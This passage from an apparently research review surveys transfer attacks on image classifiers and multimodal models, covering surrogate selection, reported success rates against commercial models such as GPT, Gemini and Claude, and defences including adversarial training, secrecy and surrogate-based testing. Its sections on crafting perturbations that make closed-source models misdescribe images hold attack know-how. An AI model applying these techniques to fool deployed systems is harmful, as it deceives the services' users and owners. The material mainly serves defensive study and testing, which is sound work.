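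Katzir and Elovici argue that no such check can be reliable, and ran four experiments to support this. In the first, the attacker knew everything about the target except its weights. They trained a surrogate and 100 targets on the same handwritten digits with the same architecture, so the networks differed only in their random starting weights. From each of 1,000 digits they made 100 different adversarial examples. On average, an example fooled a target 8% of the time, and made it give the same wrong label as the surrogate did 2% of the time.

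Success depended mostly on the original digit. Some digits gave examples that fooled many targets, but most gave examples that fooled few or none. The success rate had a standard deviation of 18 points across all the examples, but only 2 points among examples made from the same digit.

The second experiment used small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and larger networks, and the average rate rose to 36%. Examples made from the same photograph varied more than in the first experiment. Their standard deviation was 19 points, compared with 45 points overall. Even with a promising photograph, the attacker could not be sure that a particular perturbation would work.

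In the third experiment, Katzir and Elovici made matching sets of examples on two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Matching examples had the same result against a target 80% of the time, but agreement fell to 27% once Katzir and Elovici excluded cases where neither example fooled any target.

The last experiment tested the digit examples on 100 random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The examples fooled the forests 74% of the time, compared with 8% for the neural networks. However, examples that fooled many networks were only slightly more likely than others to fool many forests (a correlation of 0.24).

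These results partly reflect how Katzir and Elovici made their examples. Their method moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and stops very close to it. If the target's boundary lies even slightly further from the original image, the example fails. A real attacker would go well past the boundary. In the tests on commercial services, attacks that made the smallest possible changes were among the least successful. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to what FGSM would achieve.

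The first experiment also suggests that an attacker could improve the odds by training many models and keeping only the adversarial examples that fool nearly all of them, since so much depends on the original image. This would work best if the target were the same kind of model as the attacker's. It can fail badly against a different kind, as the random forests show, though a commercial image classifier is probably closer to a neural network than a random forest is. Selecting examples this way could raise the chance of success, but not to the near certainty that Katzir and Elovici's spies require.

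### Choosing surrogates that flatter the attack

Laboratory success rates also depend on which surrogates the researchers pick. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks that craft each example on several surrogates at once, then adjust it using a few queries to the target. The original tests of these attacks used between 3 and 20 surrogates. Brau and colleagues retested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, sometimes with surrogates from the target's own architecture family and sometimes with surrogates from other families.

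Success depended mostly on the choice of surrogates. It was high when they resembled the target and fell sharply when they came from other model families. Brau and colleagues conclude that most of the gains reported in earlier studies came from this similarity, not from the design of the attack. Using the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate never worked better than weighting them all equally. Attackers did better when they used their queries only to check whether an example had worked.

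Their results suggest why laboratory rates may not hold against commercial services, although they did not attack any such services or vary pretraining. A researcher who knows the target can include its close relatives among the surrogates, even by accident, while an attacker on a commercial service has to guess which models are related to the target. Mao and colleagues found no architecture that was best against the services, possibly because none of their surrogates was closely related to the services' models.

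### Public encoders against commercial multimodal models

The rates from 2022 are for classifiers that have probably changed since. Amazon told customers at the time that its service kept learning from new data. More recent studies mostly attack multimodal models, which take in images and text. These models reply in free-form text instead of choosing from a list of labels, so the task is no longer classification.

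*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) has a typical design. For each of 1,000 image pairs, the attacker alters the first image so that a model will describe it as if it were the second. The surrogates are three public CLIP encoders, and the attack runs for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The 15 targets include commercial and open models. Each target captions the altered image and the second image, and GPT-4o rates how similar the two captions are. The attack counts as a success if the similarity is above 0.5.

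That threshold strongly affects the result. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates at stricter thresholds for its own attack, PRAF-Attack, and the earlier M-Attack. The table shows some of these rates as percentages.

| Target | M-Attack, threshold 0.8 | M-Attack, threshold 0.9 | PRAF-Attack, threshold 0.8 |
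|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4 | 6.4 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 25.5 |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2 | 2.0 | 30.7 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cut M-Attack's average success rate from about 10% to 2% on the same images and captions. PRAF-Attack's advantage over M-Attack may come partly from its larger and more varied set of surrogates. M-Attack used three CLIP encoders, while PRAF-Attack used those three plus DINOv2 and a small open multimodal model.

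*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, because its own attack and two earlier ones use the same three CLIP encoders. It also reports that attacks succeeded less often as the similarity threshold rose. Even when a model's reply described the image the attacker wanted, the reply sometimes kept details from the original. A high similarity score therefore does not mean the model has entirely mistaken one image for the other.

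Newer commercial models remain vulnerable by the looser measures. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% against three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier attack. But the average similarity was only about 0.54. M-Attack had nearly the same average similarity against GPT-4o, and fewer than a quarter of its examples passed a threshold of 0.8.

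Other attacks aim only to make the description wrong. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses ALBEF, a public model pretrained on images and text, as the surrogate. An attack succeeds if the CLIP similarity between the image and the target model's caption falls below a reference level. Averaged over levels from 0.20 to 0.40, the success rate was 67.71% against Claude 3.5 and 67.46% against GPT-4o. These figures cannot be ranked against those based on the similarity between two captions, because the two measures have no simple relation.

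These studies partly support the claim that pretraining saves attackers effort. An attacker who uses CLIP encoders as surrogates can change how some commercial models describe an image without training anything. But a study that uses only pretrained surrogates cannot measure how much pretraining adds. It is also unclear whether the attacks work because the commercial models contain parts related to CLIP, or because models trained on huge collections of images and captions learn similar features anyway. Researchers could test this on open multimodal models, where they can check which encoder each one contains. If attacks made on CLIP worked much better against open models built on CLIP than against others of similar ability, a shared checkpoint would be the likelier explanation.

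## What the owner of a classifier can do

An owner can decide how much the classifier has in common with public checkpoints, which any attacker can download. Not every owner needs to defend against transfer attacks. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of medical systems to do so if users have a reason to manipulate the output and could alter the input unnoticed. For example, a clinic that earns money from each treatment might gain from false diagnoses, and it supplies the images itself.

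### Avoiding standard parts

Bortsova and colleagues suggest replacing popular architectures with custom ones, pretrained weights with random initialization, and public training data with private data. They recommend this only alongside explicit defences, and only if it doesn't make the classifier much worse or much slower to develop.

The paper's own results show that the effect of dropping pretraining varies with the task and the dataset size. With the larger retinal dataset, dropping pretraining lowers accuracy somewhat when there is no attack, and a well-matched attack can still push the classifier's ranking below chance. With the smaller one, a classifier trained from scratch barely changes under attack, but it is close to useless even without one. On tissue slides, dropping pretraining doesn't reduce accuracy, but with the larger dataset it makes the classifier more vulnerable to an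 attacker who also starts from random weights. The advice to drop pretraining therefore can't be a general rule, and an owner has to test it on the task in question.

Much of the benefit also depends on the attacker guessing wrong and using a pretrained surrogate.

### Disclosing less

Bortsova and colleagues advise owners not to publish the architecture, the starting weights, the names of public training datasets, or details of the patients and scanners, so that attackers have to guess them. They exempt the methods and data used to evaluate the system, because outsiders need these to check that it is safe. They expect some attackers to work inside the health system already, and withholding the other information from the public may not help against those attackers.

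Hiding a classifier's weights alone does little to protect it. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. Eleven succeeded more than 40% of the time. LGV, which doesn't query the target, succeeded 90.11% of the time using a surrogate with a different architecture. All 13 succeeded less than 17% of the time against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. The surrogates were trained on the same public dataset as the target, so the experiment doesn't show how much keeping the training data secret would help.

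In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured the effect of disclosing whether the owner has defended the classifier at all. They tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using both ordinary surrogates and surrogates with published defences. They then treated the results as a game in which the attacker tries to maximise the target's errors and the owner tries to minimise them. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that the target misclassified under VNI-FGSM, an iterative attack related to FGSM.

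| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

An attacker who knows that the target has a defence will choose a defended surrogate, and the target will get 36.41% of the images wrong. An owner who keeps quiet can do slightly better by occasionally deploying an ordinary model. If $q$ is the probability of doing so, the attacker gains nothing from choosing one surrogate over the other when

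$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) = 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q),$$

which gives $q \approx 0.215$. The target then gets 36.07% wrong whichever surrogate the attacker picks, so secrecy has saved the owner 0.34 percentage points.

The owner lost something by disclosing in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the owner lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, and their figures support this, though the effect is small. A sensible owner nearly always uses a defence, so the attacker can guess this without being told. In the example above, the attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time.

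Secrecy about pretraining probably has the same limit. If most owners in a field start from ImageNet weights, an attacker loses little by assuming that this one did too, so secrecy mainly protects an owner who did something unusual. However, the game covers only the presence of a defence, and knowing the exact checkpoint or training data could help an attacker much more.

### Changing the tuning

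Owners who want the accuracy of a public checkpoint can at least tune all its weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend this because full fine-tuning beat last-layer tuning in all their tests, whether or not the classifier was under attack. The main drawback is the extra computation. In tests by Arakelyan and colleagues, full fine-tuning also weakened attacks from fine-tuned surrogates, but not attacks on the bare backbone.

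A larger checkpoint may help too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with WideResNet-101-2, about eleven times the size, average accuracy under attack rose from 16.71% to 29.64%, and accuracy on clean images from 90.24% to 93.01%. But these were white-box attacks, and the gain may not hold against transfer attacks. Among the heavily defended ImageNet models that Djilani and colleagues tested, larger versions were slightly better at withstanding white-box attacks but no better at withstanding transfer attacks.

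### Robust pretraining

Adversarial training goes further by changing what the network learns. At each step, the developer perturbs the training images to raise the loss, then updates the weights to lower it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which the developer usually approximates with PGD, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. A developer can train this way during pretraining, fine-tuning, or both.

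In 2019, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika used adversarial training in both pretraining and fine-tuning. According to Bortsova and colleagues' summary, ordinary ImageNet pretraining did not make adversarially fine-tuned networks more robust to white-box attacks, but adversarial pretraining made them much more robust. This left open what happens when the owner fine-tunes a robust checkpoint in the ordinary way, which requires the least computation from the owner because someone else has already done the adversarial training.

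Zhang and colleagues tested that option and added a remedy of their own, Discrepancy Mitigating. It starts from a robust checkpoint and then penalises steepness, meaning how far the backbone's features move for a given change in the pixels:

$$\mathrm{LL}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i'} \frac{\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_i')\rVert_1}{\lVert x_i - x_i' \rVert_\infty}$$

Here $f$ is the backbone and $x_i'$ is any allowed perturbed version of image $x_i$. If changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the features by a total of 2, the steepness is 200. The fine-tuning loss is the usual loss plus 500 times the steepness. The table gives percentage accuracy before and under a white-box attack for four of the seven datasets.

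| Dataset | Ordinary checkpoint, ordinary tuning | Robust checkpoint, ordinary tuning | Adversarial training in both stages | Discrepancy Mitigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 89.78 → 15.70 | 86.02 → 75.44 | 71.52 → 64.49 | 86.48 → 77.73 |
| Cars | 81.25 → 18.57 | 61.87 → 45.49 | 65.39 → 59.02 | 64.83 → 53.46 |
| Food | 78.93 → 22.30 | 70.48 → 44.50 | 67.54 → 58.48 | 70.04 → 47.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54 → 1.34 | 95.78 → 66.10 | 90.88 → 86.93 | 95.62 → 88.63 |

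Switching to a robust checkpoint removed most of the fragility on pets and lowered clean accuracy by less than four points. On cars, it lowered clean accuracy by 19 points, which many owners would not accept. Discrepancy Mitigating had the highest accuracy under attack on five of the seven datasets, but it also lowered clean accuracy on cars by 16 points. The attack was also very weak, with probably an eighth of the budget that Djilani and colleagues used.

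None of these figures measures transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested their remedy only against attacks that use the target's own gradient, and in 2021 Bortsova and colleagues called the effect of adversarial pretraining on black-box attacks an open question. They saw reasons to expect either answer. A robust checkpoint was trained to resist attacks on a large and varied set of images, and some of that resistance may survive fine-tuning. But if shared pretraining of any kind makes networks alike, two networks fine-tuned from the same robust checkpoint may also share its remaining weaknesses. An owner could test this for a particular task by fine-tuning one target from an ordinary checkpoint and another from a robust one, then attacking both with adversarial examples made on surrogates of each kind.

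### Whether published robust models help attackers

Attackers can download robust models as easily as owners can. RobustBench, a public benchmark of defences, distributes dozens of them. Researchers disagree about how much these models help as surrogates.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) concludes that robust models make better surrogates in general. The team adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet, then used ordinary and robust versions of four small architectures to attack ordinary and robust versions of eight large ones. Fenaux and colleagues found instead that robust surrogates work best against robust targets and ordinary surrogates against ordinary targets. The table gives the percentage of images that the targets misclassified, averaged over models and, for Fenaux and colleagues, over attacks. The robust surrogate shown for Fenaux and colleagues is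 the one with intermediate robustness.

| Study, dataset and budget | Target | Before attack | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Ordinary | 21.7 | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Robust | 35.7 | 51.9 | 86.8 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
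| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |

In both studies, robust surrogates work better against robust targets. The results differ only for ordinary targets, against which Djilani and colleagues found ordinary surrogates more effective. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, ordinary surrogates beat robust ones against an ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points on average, while robust surrogates were about 6 points better against robust targets.

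The most likely reason for the conflict is the perturbation budget. Awad and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large as the other two teams did on ImageNet, and eight times as large as those their own robust models had learned to resist. They also examined which pixels most affected one architecture's answers. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. A perturbation made on the robust version may therefore blur the object itself, which would mislead almost any classifier if the budget is large enough, but hardly any if it is small.

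Results in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) support the same conclusion. PGD examples made on a robust Swin-B at 16/255 fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, while examples made on a robust ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. The surrogates differ, so the budget may not explain the whole drop. None of these studies tested the same robust surrogates at both budgets against the same ordinary targets.

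Even at the large budget, an ordinary surrogate could beat a robust one if it closely matched the target. In the detailed results of Awad and colleagues, an ordinary DenseNet121 lowered an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45% accuracy, compared with 11.95% for the robust DenseNet121. Ordinary surrogates also did better within the EfficientNet and vision transformer families. The effect of a robust surrogate also depends on the attack algorithm. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, LGV was the only attack that worked almost as well from robust surrogates as from ordinary ones. It retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, which may undo the surrogate's adversarial training.

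Fenaux and colleagues also report that, among robust models, a surrogate's robustness does not correlate with transfer. Because the finding is limited to robust models, it conflicts less than it seems to with other studies and with their own other results. They used each of ten defended CIFAR-10 models, ranging from the least to the most robust, as a surrogate to attack other defended models. The correlations for the nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

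Adversarial training still looks worthwhile where the loss of accuracy is acceptable. At 4/255, attacks raised the error rate of the robust ImageNet targets by only about four percentage points, even when the attacker had a robust surrogate. However, in the study by Awad and colleagues, the robust versions of the eight target architectures were on average 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones. Publishing a robust model mainly puts other owners with similar defences at risk.

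### When one defence fails, others may follow

Wang and colleagues argue that defences of the same type share weaknesses, so an attacker who beats a public defence can also beat private ones of that type. Besides robust classifiers, they tested purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches the classifier, for example by blurring it, compressing it or rebuilding it with an image generator. Adversarial images made using one fast purifier succeeded against other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

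That result may overstate the risk to owners, because every purifier in the test protected the same ResNet-50, and the attacker had that classifier's weights. Wang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifier, and they point out that attacks on some purifiers still transferred poorly to others. But the test represents an owner who puts a private purifier in front of an unmodified public checkpoint, and an owner with a private classifier should be harder to attack.

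Attacks transferred much less often between robust classifiers. PGD examples made on one of four robust architectures fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average at the same budget. The warning that an attack on one model will work on its whole family is therefore well supported for purifiers in front of a known classifier, but so far only weakly supported for adversarially trained classifiers.

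These results complicate Fenaux and colleagues' suggestion that owners could combine different defences and keep the mixture secret. Switching at random between several purifiers would achieve little if the same altered image gets past all of them. A mixture of defences from different families might work better, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer from one family to another.

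### Testing with several surrogates

An owner who tests a classifier with only one badly matched surrogate will think it safer than it is. For example, testing the pretrained retinal classifier only with randomly initialised surrogates would have missed how much damage attacks from a pretrained surrogate can do. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack raised error by 4.61 points when it used ordinary surrogates and by 17.19 points when it used a defended one. Fenaux and colleagues therefore think earlier benchmarks badly understated the danger to such models.

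Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing test surrogates by their measured similarity to the target. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares which images two networks represent as alike, given the same set of images, and scores the match from 0 to 1. They recommend that the owner test with at least one very similar surrogate and at least one dissimilar one, and preferably with five or more in all. The dissimilar surrogates are meant to find weaknesses that the similar ones miss. As starting points, they suggest a score above 0.55 for similar surrogates and below 0.35 for dissimilar ones, because most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57.

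This is a proposal without experiments. CKA also compares everything the networks represent, not just the fragile features that an attack exploits. Owners have the target's gradients too, so they can directly measure gradient alignment, which Demontis and colleagues found to be a good predictor of how well attacks transfer.

Measured similarity should supplement a deliberate choice of what the surrogates share with the target. Bortsova and colleagues recommend varying pretraining, training data and architecture, and suggest adding the loss function, image processing and data augmentation. For a classifier fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, a reasonable set would include:

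- the bare checkpoint;
- a surrogate fine-tuned from that checkpoint on the owner's data, and another fine-tuned on outside data;
- a surrogate from a different checkpoint with the same source data;
- a surrogate trained from random weights on the owner's data;
- a robust surrogate, if the target has a defence.

The surrogate built from the owner's data and checkpoint shows what a well-informed insider could do, while the others show what an outsider could do. The owner should report each surrogate's result separately. The report should also include the share of images that got past the target using at least one surrogate, because the strict oracle for deepfake detectors did far better than the average surrogate.

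Testing with a large perturbation can also make a classifier look weaker than it is. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest of seven attacks fooled other ordinary classifiers 71.9% of the time with a perturbation of 16/255, but 14.3% of the time at 4/255. They argue that the larger perturbation may just damage the image, so their main test uses the smaller one and includes only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. At 16/255, they also measure how often the target gives one particular wrong label, which general damage to the image is unlikely to cause, and the same attack succeeded 11.7% of the time.

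No single perturbation budget suits every kind of image. Bortsova and colleagues found the same perturbation easier to see on chest X-rays than on retinal photographs or tissue slides, and they recommend using the largest budget that still goes unnoticed. They judged visibility by eye and with a standard similarity score, but think a blinded study with medical experts would be better. If nobody checks the images before they reach the classifier, the attacker doesn't need to hide the perturbation, so the owner should test larger budgets as well.
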